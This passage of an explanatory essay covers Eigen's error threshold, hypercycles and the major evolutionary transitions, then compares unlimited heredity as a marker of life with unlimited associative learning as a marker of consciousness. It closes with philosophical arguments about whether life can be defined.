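### The limit set by copying errors

Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate the copying must be. Suppose the best sequence in a population produces σ copies for every copy that an average competitor produces, and copying gets each unit wrong with probability u. A strand of L units then comes out perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e⁻ᵘᴸ when u is small. The best sequence can hold its place only if its advantage makes up for its spoiled copies:

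σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1, or approximately L < ln σ / u

If the best sequence has a tenfold advantage (σ = 10) and copying gets one unit in a hundred wrong (u = 0.01), the maximum length is about 230 units. At that length only about one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the tenfold advantage. With one unit in twenty wrong (u = 0.05), the maximum is about 46. If the best sequence is longer than the maximum, which biologists call the error threshold, its mutants replace it.

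A larger advantage increases the maximum length surprisingly little. With one error per hundred units, a hundredfold advantage raises the maximum from 230 to 460 units, whereas copying ten times as accurately raises it to 2,300. However, the formula assumes that every miscopied strand is inferior. If many errors are harmless, useful strands can be somewhat longer than the calculated maximum.

Chemical cycles that copy as a whole have a similar problem. Some molecules are lost to side reactions at each step, and since the cycle doubles what it starts with, it can grow only if more than half of them survive a full turn. In Szathmáry's version of the calculation, a cycle can have at most 68 steps if 99 per cent of the molecules take the right path at each step, and only six if 90 per cent do. Enzymes solve this problem for metabolism, as they do for template copying, but a world without life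 has no evolved enzymes.

### Eigen's paradox and the ways out

The error threshold quantifies Eigen's paradox, which is that early templates were too short to encode the enzymes that would have let them grow longer. If one unit in twenty is miscopied, selection can maintain strands of only about 46 units. Instructions for a good copying enzyme that took up 200 units would therefore have to be spread over five competing strands.

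Eigen's own solution was the hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps to copy the next and the last helps the first. Because each member depends on another's help, none benefits from driving the others out. But hypercycles are vulnerable to parasites, replicators that receive help and give none. *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (2017) describes a replicator that contains both the instructions for a copying enzyme and a signal by which the enzyme recognises the replicator. In present-day replicators, such signals are much shorter than genes. A mutant could therefore lose the instructions but keep the signal, and the enzyme would still copy it, probably faster because it is shorter. Szathmáry concludes that hypercycles are stable only until their members evolve.

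He also warns that many writers misuse "hypercycle" for any set of molecules that collectively produce one another. In a true hypercycle, each member copies itself and also gets help from another member, so its growth follows different mathematics.

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith propose that competition between the first templates was weaker than Eigen's problem assumes. A strand and its complement tend to stick together, and neither can serve as a template while stuck. This happens more often as a sequence becomes more common, so its growth slows and leaves room for rarer sequences. A varied population could then survive where simple exponential growth would have left only one sequence.

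They also suggest that templates first cooperated on mineral surfaces. In a well-stirred pond, a parasite can benefit from helpers anywhere, but on a surface replicators react only with their neighbours. Where parasites become too common, few helpers are left and everything nearby grows slowly. In *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system*, Könnyű, Czárán and Szathmáry (2008) modelled replicators that support a simple metabolism on a surface. Szathmáry notes that in other simulations of this kind, replicators confined to a neighbourhood could coexist without forming a hypercycle.

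Cells keep cooperators together more efficiently. Szathmáry's stochastic corrector model, from the 1980s, relies on chance in cell division. In a simple example, a cell grows best with two templates of each of two kinds. One kind copies faster, so when the cell has eight templates, five are fast and three are slow. When the cell divides, each daughter receives four of the eight at random. In six out of seven such divisions, one daughter has two of each kind again, while the other has three fast and one slow. The balanced daughter grows faster and leaves more descendants. Selection between cells can therefore preserve the slow template, even though its share falls inside each cell. This works only if cells contain few templates, because with thousands, chance would rarely restore the balance.

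Chromosomes suppress the competition more completely. Genes on one strand are copied together, so none can replicate faster than the others, and a daughter that receives the strand receives them all. For these reasons, chromosomes spread in the corrector model even though longer strands take longer to copy. But the error threshold then applies to the whole chromosome, so copying must have become more accurate before genes joined together.

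These models explain how templates could stay together once they could copy themselves, but not how the first templates copied themselves. Szathmáry still regarded that problem as unsolved in 2015, when nobody had an RNA enzyme that could copy a wide variety of sequences, including its own.

### The major transitions

Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, see no theoretical reason why lineages should become more complex over time. Bacteria have done very well without becoming complex organisms. But some lineages did, and the two biologists suggest this happened through a few major transitions that changed how organisms store and transmit information. In many of these transitions, things that had replicated independently became able to replicate only as parts of a larger whole. For example, the ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, but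 mitochondria now multiply only inside cells.

*How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) lists the eight transitions from the 1995 book. The table shows them beside the seven in Szathmáry's 2015 revision.

| The list of 1995 | The list of 2015 |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to protocells | Protocells |
| Separate genes to chromosomes | Part of the origin of protocells |
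| RNA to DNA and proteins | The genetic code and translation, with the first prokaryotic cells |
| Prokaryotes to eukaryotes | Eukaryotic cells |
| Asexual clones to sexual populations | Not a separate transition; sex belongs to the origin of eukaryotic cells |
| Not on the list | Plastids |
| Single cells to multicellular organisms | Multicellularity |
| Solitary individuals to colonies | Eusocial animal societies |
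| Primate societies to human societies with language | Societies with natural language |

Prokaryotes, such as bacteria, lack a cell nucleus, while eukaryotes, which include plants and animals, have one. Translation is how cells make proteins from genetic instructions. Plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis, descend from bacteria that other cells engulfed. In eusocial societies, such as those of ants, only a few members reproduce.

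Szathmáry now divides each transition into three phases: the larger unit forms, it is maintained by controls on conflict among its parts, and it evolves further. Chromosomes therefore no longer have their own entry in the list of transitions. They belong to the third phase of the protocell's origin because they reduce conflict between genes that already share a cell. Szathmáry also adopts the biologist David Queller's distinction between fraternal transitions, in which similar units join, and egalitarian ones, in which different units do. Multicellularity is fraternal because an animal's cells are alike at first and specialise later, while the origin of eukaryotic cells is egalitarian because they arose from unlike partners.

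Unlimited heredity is not a separate entry on either list. The 1995 list starts with molecules that already replicate, and Szathmáry does not count the origin of the first hereditary replicators as an evolutionary transition, because there could be no Darwinian evolution before them. In his view, unlimited heredity developed within the transitions. New systems of inheritance begin with a few types and later acquire a practically endless number. This happened with genes, language, and epigenetic inheritance, which includes the chemical marks on DNA that keep a dividing liver cell producing more liver cells.

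Unlimited heredity therefore arose more than once, so anyone who uses it as a marker of life has to specify which kind they mean. Human language also has unlimited heredity, but it appeared billions of years after the first cells. A conversation shows that there are living speakers, but it marks the last transition on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list.

Genetic inheritance could have become unlimited very early. Even with one copying error in twenty units, the example above allowed strands of about 46 units. There are about 5 × 10²⁷ possible sequences of that length, and one molecule of each would together weigh more than 100 tonnes. The possible sequences would far outnumber the strands in any small pond, so even strands this short would have unlimited heredity, perhaps before there were cells to contain them. But they would hold too little information to build a cell. The number of possible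 types shows how far evolution could go, while the error threshold limits how much information it can keep at any one time. A definition based only on the number of types could therefore place unlimited heredity well before anything Gánti would call alive.

### Defining life by evolution

Several scientists include evolution in their definitions of life. The best-known example is the working definition NASA uses in its search for extraterrestrial life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution".

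A strong argument for such definitions is that evolution explains so much about organisms. Natural selection explains why a bird's wing suits the air and why an enzyme fits the molecule it acts on. Ma (2016), in *The essence of life*, argues that it even explains organisms' ability to sustain themselves. Because competitors are always short of energy and raw materials, a variant that can use something plentiful, such as sunlight or carbon dioxide, has an advantage. As lineages accumulate such abilities, they depend less on ready-made supplies. Such definitions also exclude storms and convection currents, which maintain an orderly pattern by drawing energy from outside but do not evolve. And since they do not mention DNA, they could apply to organisms with a different chemistry.

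The chemist Leslie Orgel similarly proposed that things are alive if they reproduce and have a high information content that results from natural selection. The blog post *what is life again* objects that he does not say how to measure the information. Joyce supplies a measure for strands such as RNA. A strand of n units, each of x possible kinds, has xⁿ possible sequences, and if all are equally likely, any one represents log₂(xⁿ) bits. RNA has four kinds of unit, so a strand of 40 units can carry up to 80 bits. Joyce excludes bits that the system received from elsewhere, so scientists who copy a bacterium's genome into a new cell have not created a new form of life. He suggests that a new form of life exists when a system has more heritable bits of its own than it needed to get started. His laboratory's self-copying RNA enzymes do not pass this test.

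This measure makes the disagreement with Gánti clear. A template made of one kind of monomer has x = 1, so log₂(1ⁿ) is zero whatever its length. The basic chemoton, which Gánti considers alive, therefore has no heritable bits by Joyce's count. Joyce says that a similar case, a chemical cycle inside a compartment that grows and divides, would be an interesting chemical process but would involve no heritable bits.

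The most familiar objection to evolutionary definitions of life is that only populations evolve, not individual organisms. An old rabbit may be unable to have more young, and even a fertile one cannot reproduce alone. If being alive meant being able to evolve, no individual rabbit would be alive.

Ma replies that the NASA definition combines two concepts that need separate definitions. A life form is a form that can undergo Darwinian evolution, and a living entity is a chemical system that sustains itself. An old rabbit that will have no descendants is a living entity, and it has a life form because the form of the rabbit can still evolve. A virus also has a life form, but it is not a living entity, because it has no metabolism outside a host cell. Ma adds that the two concepts remain connected, since living entities in nature result from Darwinian evolution.

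This answers the objection, but the capacity to evolve then can't distinguish a living rabbit from one that died a minute ago. The dead rabbit has the same DNA as it had when it was alive, and its form can evolve as well as before. In Ma's terms, the difference is that the dead rabbit no longer sustains itself. Evolution then explains how rabbits came to exist, but whether a particular rabbit is alive depends on something closer to Gánti's criteria. *Origins of Genetic Coding* (2023) similarly complains that the NASA definition's appeal to evolution obscures the problem of how individual organisms persist, which they must do before they can take part in natural selection.

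Human red blood cells also count against making unlimited heredity a requirement for every living thing. They have no nucleus and so no DNA to pass on, yet they live for about 120 days, and Jablonka, Ginsburg and Bronfman accept in *Consciousness as we know it* that they are alive. Unlimited heredity can still be a marker of life, because lacking a marker doesn't show that something isn't alive. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith can avoid the difficulty if their claim is about life as a whole, because red blood cells come from cells that do have DNA.

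Evolution may also have begun too gradually to provide a sharp boundary. *The ecology–evolution continuum and the origin of life* (2023) argues that genetic heredity is too complicated to have arisen without an earlier process of adaptation. According to the paper, self-amplifying chemical cycles could have provided that process, because once started they tend to persist while supplied with material and energy, and this persistence is a basic form of inheritance. Szathmáry also speaks of a grey zone in which chemistry and evolution first overlapped. Someone who places the origin of life in that zone can accept unlimited heredity as evidence that evolution was well under way, but not that life had just begun.

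## Ginsburg, Jablonka and Birch's case for one marker per transition

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka use a marker to show that a transition is complete, not when it began, so a grey zone between chemistry and life isn't a problem for them. A bacterium is clearly alive and a molecule of sugar clearly isn't, but they allow that nobody can say for certain whether a chemoton without a template is. They expect consciousness to have doubtful cases too, and they propose to start from the clear ones.

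### The method

Their method has four steps. Researchers agree on a list of hallmarks, then look for a transition marker, a capacity that requires all of them, at least when it arises without help from systems that already have it. They then model a system that could have this capacity and try to work out when it first evolved.

| Step | Life | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| List the hallmarks | Boundary, metabolism, stability, information storage, regulation, growth, reproduction, death | Eight capacities, including attention, agency and the integration of information over time |
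| Find one capacity that requires them all | Unlimited heredity | Unlimited associative learning (UAL) |
| Model the system behind it | The chemoton | A network of units for sensing, moving, valuing and remembering |
| Date its appearance | No date proposed | The Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago, for the first animals with UAL |

The account of unlimited heredity as a marker is less complete than the proposal about consciousness that it inspired. Birch and colleagues ask whether anyone can date unlimited heredity to a geological period, but they do not suggest one.

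The steps also came in a different order for life. In Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2015 account, the chemoton came before the marker. Bronfman and colleagues could not follow that order because they thought science was far from having a model that would generate all the features of consciousness. They chose the marker first and planned to work back to the system that makes it possible, which they call reverse engineering. Similarly, someone who knew only that a sealed machine could play chess might work out that it must store the positions of the pieces.

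The order matters because a model built before the marker can be used to check it. A chemoton with one kind of monomer, for example, meets Gánti's criteria but lacks unlimited heredity. A model built to explain UAL will have UAL by design. It may show what UAL requires, but it can't independently show that a system that meets those requirements is conscious.

### The hallmarks of consciousness

Bronfman and colleagues compiled their list by surveying work by philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists. The table gives the eight hallmarks in the 2020 version, each with a sign an observer might use to recognise it.

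| Hallmark | What it means | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | Perception, memory and evaluation share their information | Learning to distinguish patterns that combine several senses |
| Binding and differentiation | The animal perceives a blue box, not blueness and boxness separately | Distinguishing complex patterns |
| Selective attention and exclusion | Some stimuli stand out and others recede | Learning suffers when something distracts the animal |
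| Intentionality | The animal represents the world and its own body | Pursuing a goal that it represents |
| Integration over time | Information from different moments comes together | Learning across a gap in time |
| An evaluative system | Things have positive or negative value for the animal, and their value can change | Learning that a good sign has become a bad one |
| Agency and embodiment | The animal controls what its body does | Exploring by moving, sensing the result and moving again |
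| Self-other distinction | The animal separates the effects of its own movements from outside events | In people, a stroke can damage the distinction, and some then disown a limb |

"Intentionality" is a philosopher's term for being about something, as a map is about a town, and it does not mean acting on purpose.

Some of these signs are also parts of UAL. Learning across a gap in time, for example, is both the sign of integration over time and one of UAL's five elements, so it is easy to accept that UAL requires this hallmark. This is harder to accept for the self-other distinction, because the sign Birch and colleagues give for it comes from human patients who can say that an arm does not feel like theirs. The claim that UAL requires this distinction therefore depends much more on argument.

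### The five elements of UAL

Birch and colleagues define UAL as associative learning with five features. Honeybees illustrate all five, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. Compound stimuli. The animal can learn about a combination of features as a whole. Suppose a bee finds sugar water wherever it meets blue together with the scent of lavender, but finds none where it meets either alone. It can choose correctly only by responding to the combination. Experimenters have found that honeybees can learn about compound visual stimuli.
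2. Novel stimuli. The animal can learn about something that triggers no reflex and has no value from earlier experience. Sugar on a bee's antenna would not qualify, because the bee puts out its tongue without any training. A printed pattern unlike any flower the bee has visited would qualify, and honeybees can learn about novel visual patterns.
3. Second-order conditioning. Something the animal has learned about can serve as the reward in further learning. A bee learns that scent A comes before sugar, and then meets scent B followed by scent A, with no sugar. If it comes to respond to B, it has linked B to sugar through A, and further links could make a long chain. Honeybees can do this with scents.
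4. Trace conditioning. The animal can learn even if the signal stops before the reward arrives. A bee might smell a scent, then clean air, and then receive sugar. Honeybees seem capable of a simple form of this, but a trace of scent may linger, so experimenters can't be sure that the gap was real.
5. Flexible revaluation. The animal quickly changes the value it gives to a stimulus or an action. In reversal learning, scent A signals sugar and scent B does not, until the experimenter swaps them and the bee has to change its choice. Birch and colleagues cite a study of such learning in honeybees. They also have a stricter test in mind, in which the reward itself loses its value, as when a food has made an animal ill.

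Birch and colleagues call these five skills a natural cluster, meaning that they share mechanisms and tend to occur together. A bee that recognises a flower from a glimpse of one petal completes a pattern from a part. If the bee already associates the whole flower with food, learning something new about the petal is a kind of second-order conditioning. To compare two flowers, the bee has to remember the first while it examines the second, which requires memory across a gap. These skills would be of little use if the bee could not also revise the value it assigns to a flower, since a spider may move into a good one.

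The argument relies heavily on the cluster because nobody had tested all the components of UAL together in any animal when Birch and colleagues wrote. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish had all shown second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compounds, but in separate experiments. A direct test would combine them, for example by asking whether a rat can learn a two-link chain of associations that involves unfamiliar compounds and a time gap. In honeybees, the evidence is also split between senses. Much of the evidence on compounds comes from vision, while the evidence on second-order and trace conditioning comes from smell. Birch and colleagues admit that bees might use different mechanisms for the two senses, neither of which amounts to UAL.

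If the five elements form a cluster, a species that has one of them should be more likely to have the others. They should also develop together in young animals, and brain damage that impairs one should impair the rest to some extent. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats. Birch and colleagues predict that it will also impair second-order conditioning and learning about novel compound stimuli, while perhaps sparing simpler learning. A patient who completely lost trace conditioning but kept the other elements would count against the cluster.

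### Why UAL is said to require every hallmark

Birch and colleagues argue that UAL requires each hallmark, though only in some basic form. To learn about a sight and a sound together, an animal has to combine information from both senses, which requires global accessibility. It needs binding to build compound stimuli, and selective attention to pick them out from the background. It has to represent stimuli to store links between them, and integrate information over time to learn chains of actions. Without an evaluative system, nothing could act as a reward or a punishment. The animal also needs agency to select actions and learn their results, and agency requires a body. Finally, it has to distinguish the effects of its own movements from outside events, or it would confuse what it had done with what had happened to it.

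### The case for using a marker

The method's main attraction is that researchers can work on a common problem without first settling what consciousness is. One scientist may think consciousness consists in broadcasting information through the brain, and another that it began with bodily feelings such as hunger. Both can still ask which species are capable of UAL, what sort of brain it requires and when it evolved. Each could use the other's answers even if they never agreed on a theory.

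This works only if theorists accept the same hallmarks, and Birch and colleagues make that easier by asking them to agree only that the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness, not that they are necessary. Suppose one theorist thinks binding is enough for consciousness, while another requires binding and agency. They disagree about an animal that has binding alone, but both regard an animal with binding and agency as conscious. Adding a third capacity would satisfy a theorist who also requires that one, and the first two would still agree. Even a panpsychist, who thinks all matter is conscious to some degree, can accept that an animal with all eight hallmarks is conscious.

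With a long list of hallmarks, fewer animals will have all of them, and the marker will miss more of the animals that are conscious. Supporters of higher-order theories would also say that an animal with all eight hallmarks might feel nothing. They hold that a mental state is conscious only if the animal represents itself as being in that state, and none of the eight is the ability to represent one's own mental states. Birch and colleagues reply that these theorists have no convincing evidence that such an ability is necessary. That may be right, but in saying so they are taking a side in the dispute about theories that the method was supposed to avoid. If they added the ability to the list, they would have to show that UAL requires it too.

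Researchers can also look for the marker in animals whose brains are very different from ours. Language and symbolic art would technically qualify as markers of consciousness, but they would show only that it existed by the time of modern humans, which nobody seriously doubts. Searching for a mammal's brain structures would exclude insects and octopuses from the start, whereas learning can be tested with similar procedures in a goldfish, a bee or an octopus. Bronfman and colleagues use this point to argue against the view that fish cannot feel pain because they lack a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain.

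The link between UAL and consciousness can also be tested, at least in people, who can report what they experience. Birch and colleagues predict that a person will never achieve UAL with a stimulus they did not consciously experience. An experimenter might briefly show an unfamiliar picture, then immediately mask it with another image. If the person reports not seeing the picture, simple conditioning may still occur, but trace conditioning should not. The same should hold for people with blindsight, who respond to objects in part of their visual field without consciously seeing them.

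Bronfman and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which people became conditioned to masked pictures of angry faces but not to those of flowers or mushrooms. They suggest that the brain already stores patterns for angry faces, so even a faint signal can activate them. Later experimenters, however, found conditioning to pictures of wallabies that people did not consciously see. This is a problem for Bronfman and colleagues' explanation, but it is not a case of unconscious UAL, because the experiment did not involve second-order conditioning. The prediction would fail if someone learned a chain of links about unfamiliar compounds without being aware of them. If the prediction held, it would show that people need to be conscious of what they learn in this way, but researchers would still need a reason to extend the result to bees.

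### Positive only, and no later than

Birch and colleagues call UAL a positive marker because only its presence is informative. Bronfman and colleagues apply this to newborn babies and to children born without most of the cerebral hemispheres, who may be incapable of UAL. They still regard both groups as capable of consciousness because the children have working brain systems that evolved to support UAL.

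This reasoning doesn't help with a species that never had UAL. A newborn has ancestors with UAL, but a sea slug may not. Bronfman and colleagues do not rule out some degree of sentience in an animal with only some of the components of UAL. But they think that sentience would not last in evolution without selection for UAL, just as a protocell with limited heredity might be alive but leave no lasting lineage.

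The marker also shows only the latest date by which a lineage became conscious, which is when it acquired UAL. A better marker could push that date back, but finding UAL in another ancient animal could never show that consciousness began more recently than researchers had thought.

### Which animals, and since when

Ginsburg and Jablonka's conjecture covers most vertebrates, some arthropods and the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). These groups have very different brains, but Bronfman and colleagues point to structures in each that store compound patterns. Vertebrates have the hippocampus, insects have the mushroom bodies, and octopuses have the vertical and superior frontal lobes.

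They exclude the sea slug *Aplysia* because it can only strengthen or weaken links between stimuli that already trigger its reflexes, so it fails the requirement of novelty. They exclude the nematode *C. elegans* because it has been shown to learn about the parts of a compound stimulus but never about the whole. Snails are a less clear case. The pond snail *Lymnaea* shows second-order conditioning with simple tastes, and Bronfman and colleagues suspect that some land snails have UAL. Birch and colleagues call the claim that such groups lack UAL very tentative and say new experiments could easily refute it.

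Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods are only distantly related, and many of the animals between them on the tree of life seem to lack UAL. The simplest explanation is that UAL and consciousness both evolved three times. If UAL turns out to be much more widespread, there may have been fewer origins. Bronfman and colleagues date the first two origins, in arthropods and vertebrates, to the middle of the Cambrian, and the third, in cephalopods, to about 250 million years later.

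The date for UAL in vertebrates comes from living species. If all or most of them have UAL, their common ancestor probably had it, and vertebrates appeared in the Cambrian. But the four species with the best evidence (rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish) share an ancestor that lived after the Cambrian, so it would help to test lampreys, whose lineage split off earlier. For arthropods, the conjecture covers only some living species, and UAL in bees and flies could have evolved long after the first arthropods. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore rely on fossil arthropod brains from the Cambrian, which they think had the right organisation for UAL.

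They also make the bolder claim that learning helped to drive the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many new kinds of animal in the Cambrian period. Animals that could learn found new food and new places to live, predators and prey had to adapt to one another, and species diversified. Birch and colleagues treat this claim as separate from the one about consciousness, and do not think experiments can test it directly. They look instead for traces of the problems that such learning would have caused. An animal that learns from partial cues will often flee from harmless noises, so they predict that UAL evolved together with ways of limiting stress and actively forgetting.

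### How the proposal changed

Ginsburg and Jablonka had been writing about learning and the origins of consciousness since 2007. In their 2015 paper, subtitled "A Gántian view", they applied Gánti's method to consciousness and named UAL as the marker. They also extended the method to rationality, as a third transition.

Two papers by Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka followed in 2016. In *The evolutionary origins of consciousness*, they presented UAL as an overt behavioural trait that an observer can test without knowing how the brain produces it. In the other paper, on the transition to minimal consciousness, they described the mechanism. They required three features of learning (compound stimuli, novelty and second-order conditioning) and proposed a network that could provide them.

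Suppose an animal comes across a black, round, rigid ball and then finds food. In the network, a sensory unit combines the ball's features into one pattern, and a reinforcement unit registers the food. An association unit then compares the reward with what the animal expected:

prediction error = λ − V

Here λ is the reward the animal receives and V is the reward it expected. The link between the pattern and the animal's response grows in proportion to the error. If the food is worth 1 and each encounter halves the error, the animal's expectation rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875. It learns less each time because the food is less of a surprise. A memory unit stores the pattern, so that later the sight of the ball is enough to prompt the response. Higher units also send predictions down to lower ones, which send back whatever the predictions missed. Neuroscientists call this predictive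 coding. Bronfman and colleagues argued that a network of this kind has all the features of minimal consciousness.

Ginsburg and Jablonka set out the theory at full length in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). According to a note by Birch and colleagues, the book still listed only three elements of UAL, but discussed gaps in time and flexible values as essential too. It also put agency, embodiment and the self under one heading. Birch reviewed the book, raised several problems and asked for clearer predictions. He then joined Ginsburg and Jablonka to write the 2020 primer, which has five elements, eight hallmarks and a list of predictions.

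The primer includes much less about mechanism. It keeps the claim that UAL requires all the hallmarks, but leaves out the 2016 network and doesn't predict which brain signals accompany consciousness. It predicts only that the signals that do will also indicate when a stimulus is available for UAL. This makes the proposal easier to accept for people with different theories, but it also weakens the support for the claim that the hallmarks belong together. Halina, Harrison and Klein, in *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* (2022), recommend returning to the earlier approach.

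Jablonka's later work, with Ginsburg and others, moved back towards mechanism. *Learning and the evolution of conscious agents* (2022) again uses the marker to reconstruct a model of the system behind it. Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, connect the theory with the global workspace, an arrangement in which many parts of the brain share selected information. In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg regrouped the elements of UAL into four learning capacities and added generalisation and categorisation. They also wrote that UAL requires an architecture closely resembling the global workspace, and that predictive coding is critical to how it works. A researcher who rejects either idea could accept the marker as the primer describes it, but would find more to dispute in the 2025 version.

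## The case against defining life, and what it implies for consciousness

A transition marker lets researchers put off defining life or consciousness. Some philosophers go further and argue that biologists should stop trying to define life, either because they still lack the theory they would need or because no definition could do what people want from it. If they are right, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka are sensible to avoid definitions. But several of these arguments also apply to lists of hallmarks, and the marker method needs such a list.

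### Water before chemistry

*Defining 'Life'* (Cleland and Chyba, 2002) compares present-day biologists with people who tried to define water before there was a theory of molecules. Those people could only list what they perceived, such as that water is wet, has no smell and quenches thirst. Alchemists thought the important feature of water was its power to dissolve things, so they called nitric acid, which has the same power, *aqua fortis*, or "strong water" (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* repeats this example). Thinking about the word "water" would not have corrected them, because chemists needed molecular theory to identify water as H₂O.

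The word "bachelor" is easier to define than "water" because human conventions determine who is a bachelor, whereas water is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whatever our conventions are. Two things can share all the features people use to recognise a natural kind and still belong to different kinds. For example, people thought jadeite and nephrite were a single mineral, jade, until chemical analysis and microscopes showed that they were different minerals.

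Cleland and Chyba think that definitions of life have the same weakness as the old definitions of water. It is hard to exclude fire from a metabolic definition of life, or crystals from a thermodynamic one. Anyone who dismisses fire as an unimportant exception must be relying on a further criterion that they have not stated. Cleland and Chyba expect such disputes to continue until biologists have a general theory of living systems, and they admit that there may never be one. If life is not a natural kind, defining it will always be a choice about how to use the word.

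Ma defines life forms and living entities separately, and he attributes the disagreement over how to define life to confusion between the two rather than to missing knowledge. Cleland and Chyba had already objected that such a division needs some justification beyond protecting a definition from the counterexample of mules, which are alive but sterile. Ma offers one, but it is based on organisms on Earth, so it can't show that every living thing elsewhere would fit his division.

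Cleland has since strengthened her position, arguing in *Thoughts on Benner's "Life, the Universe, and the Scientific Method"* (2022), a post on the site Primordial Scoop, that even chemistry supplies no necessary and sufficient conditions for water. What people call water is mostly H₂O but contains other things, and chemists explain its behaviour without a definition. The chemist Steven Benner disagrees with her more about the word "definition" than about the science. In *Defining life*, he holds that any definition gets its meaning from a theory, so his view also implies that biologists need a theory of life.

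Consciousness also lacks an agreed theory, and the eight hallmarks look rather like the early lists of water's properties. The case of jade is especially troubling for Birch and colleagues, who claim only that the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness. The features people use to recognise a kind may not be enough to make something belong to it, so an animal could have all eight hallmarks and still differ from humans in whatever makes humans conscious.

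People have one advantage over the alchemists, because everyone has a first-hand instance of consciousness. A sensation that feels exactly like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can look and taste like water without being water. No future theory could show that someone with a headache had felt nothing. Researchers can therefore keep the subject fixed while they look for a theory, much as they can with Schwitzgebel's definition by example. First-hand experience helps less with bees, because researchers have to judge from a bee's behaviour and brain alone whether it has the same kind of thing as a person with a headache.

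### One example of life

All known organisms descend from a common ancestor. *Viruses in astrobiology* concludes from this that a feature found in every organism may be essential to life or may just have been inherited from that ancestor. Someone who had met only one family, all of them red-haired, could not tell whether red hair was essential to being human. According to Zimmer (2007), Cleland thinks scientists cannot understand life until they find forms profoundly different from those on Earth.

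Cells on Earth have a metabolism, a membrane and long DNA sequences, which give them unlimited heredity. But if their common ancestor had all three, its descendants would have inherited them together, whether or not any of the three requires the others. Counting species therefore can't establish that unlimited heredity requires a living system. Biologists need an argument from chemistry, or an example that arose independently.

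The sample for consciousness is smaller in one way, since each person knows only one mind from the inside. Other people can describe their experiences, but they all belong to one species. According to *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness*, a general theory should apply to the widest possible range of systems that might be conscious and pick out features that are present only when consciousness is. A theory based on people could separate conscious from unconscious processes in the human brain and still fail for an octopus.

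On the other hand, psychologists can compare conscious and unconscious perception within the same person, as they do with masked pictures and blindsight. Ginsburg and Jablonka's conjecture would also give researchers three separate origins to study, which biologists don't have for life. If vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods each evolved the five elements of unlimited associative learning (UAL) independently, common ancestry would not explain why the elements occur together, and that would be good evidence that they form a real cluster. But it would not connect the cluster with consciousness, because researchers could count bees and octopuses as further examples of consciousness only if they already knew that these animals were conscious.

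### Machery's dilemma

In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2011) doubts that even a good theory would rescue the project of defining life. He argues that defining the everyday concept of life is impossible and defining a scientific one is pointless. He also accuses people who want a definition of switching between the two concepts. Cleland and Chyba, for instance, want scientists to discover what life is, but they use the everyday judgement that mules are alive to criticise a scientific definition.

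Machery uses the psychology of concepts to argue against defining the everyday concept of life. If people stored definitions, and "murder" meant "kill" plus some further conditions, they should take longer to process "murder" than "kill". In experiments, they processed both at the same speed. People also classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which would be odd if every member just had to meet the same definition. On one leading theory, people compare a thing with a prototype, a set of typical features none of which is necessary. A robin is closer than a penguin to the prototype of a bird.

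Machery argues that there would be many ways to set aside the judgements about what is alive that don't fit a definition, and then define life by the rest. Each way would give a different definition, and there would be no good reason to prefer any of them.

In a survey reported in *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, participants classed horses and pigs as alive 97 per cent of the time, and trees and grass 89 per cent of the time. About 80 per cent said that the viruses behind COVID-19 and the common cold are alive. This variation fits Machery's account but does not prove it, because people might each have a clear definition of life and disagree about which one is right.

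If scientists define life instead, they may end up with too many definitions. People who study the origin of life want a definition loose enough to include the simplest early systems. Researchers in artificial life have reason to want a strict one, because critics would not be impressed by a program that met a weak standard. Evolution is a practical test for life in a laboratory but a poor one for a space probe, which can't wait long enough to see any. Machery thinks a single discipline may eventually settle its own disputes, but he sees no way to choose between disciplines. Requiring living things to meet every discipline's definition would only add another definition, and perhaps only the obvious cases would meet it. If meeting any one of them were enough, that would also be a new definition, and living things would no longer all share a single set of conditions.

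This second part of the dilemma seems weaker than the first. Cooks, sailors and chemists have different interests in water, but that did not prevent chemists from discovering what it is. *Life's mechanism* (2020) argues that the real barrier to defining life is the need to combine specialist knowledge from many disciplines, which would make the variety of definitions a sign of unfinished work. Machery argues instead that nature rarely provides a single way to classify things, so the most useful classification will probably vary with the researcher's purpose. Nobody yet has the theory needed to determine whether life is an exception.

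Machery's first argument is a minor problem for research on consciousness, because Schwitzgebel claims only that people can grasp the obvious feature his examples share, not that they have a definition of consciousness in their heads. The second argument is a bigger problem, because an anaesthetist and a fish biologist might well adopt different tests of consciousness, each suited to their work, and there may be no single test that suits both.

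But we would lose more by giving up on a common notion of consciousness than by giving up on one of life. Biologists know that viruses evolve and have no metabolism of their own, and it is hard to see what further discovery would settle whether they are alive. Someone could know a great deal about a crab's nerves and behaviour and still wonder whether it feels pain when it is boiled. Some philosophers deny that there is any further fact to discover. For those who think there is one, giving each discipline its own definition of consciousness would leave out the question they most want to answer.

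### Life as one historical individual

Carlos Mariscal and W. Ford Doolittle suggest that the trouble comes from treating life as a category with conditions of membership. Many biologists and philosophers now think of a species as an individual, a particular thing with a history, rather than a class of similar organisms. Mariscal and Doolittle propose treating life on Earth the same way. They use "Life", with a capital L, to mean the last common ancestor of all known organisms together with all its descendants. A mule belongs to Life because of its ancestry, whether or not it can reproduce.

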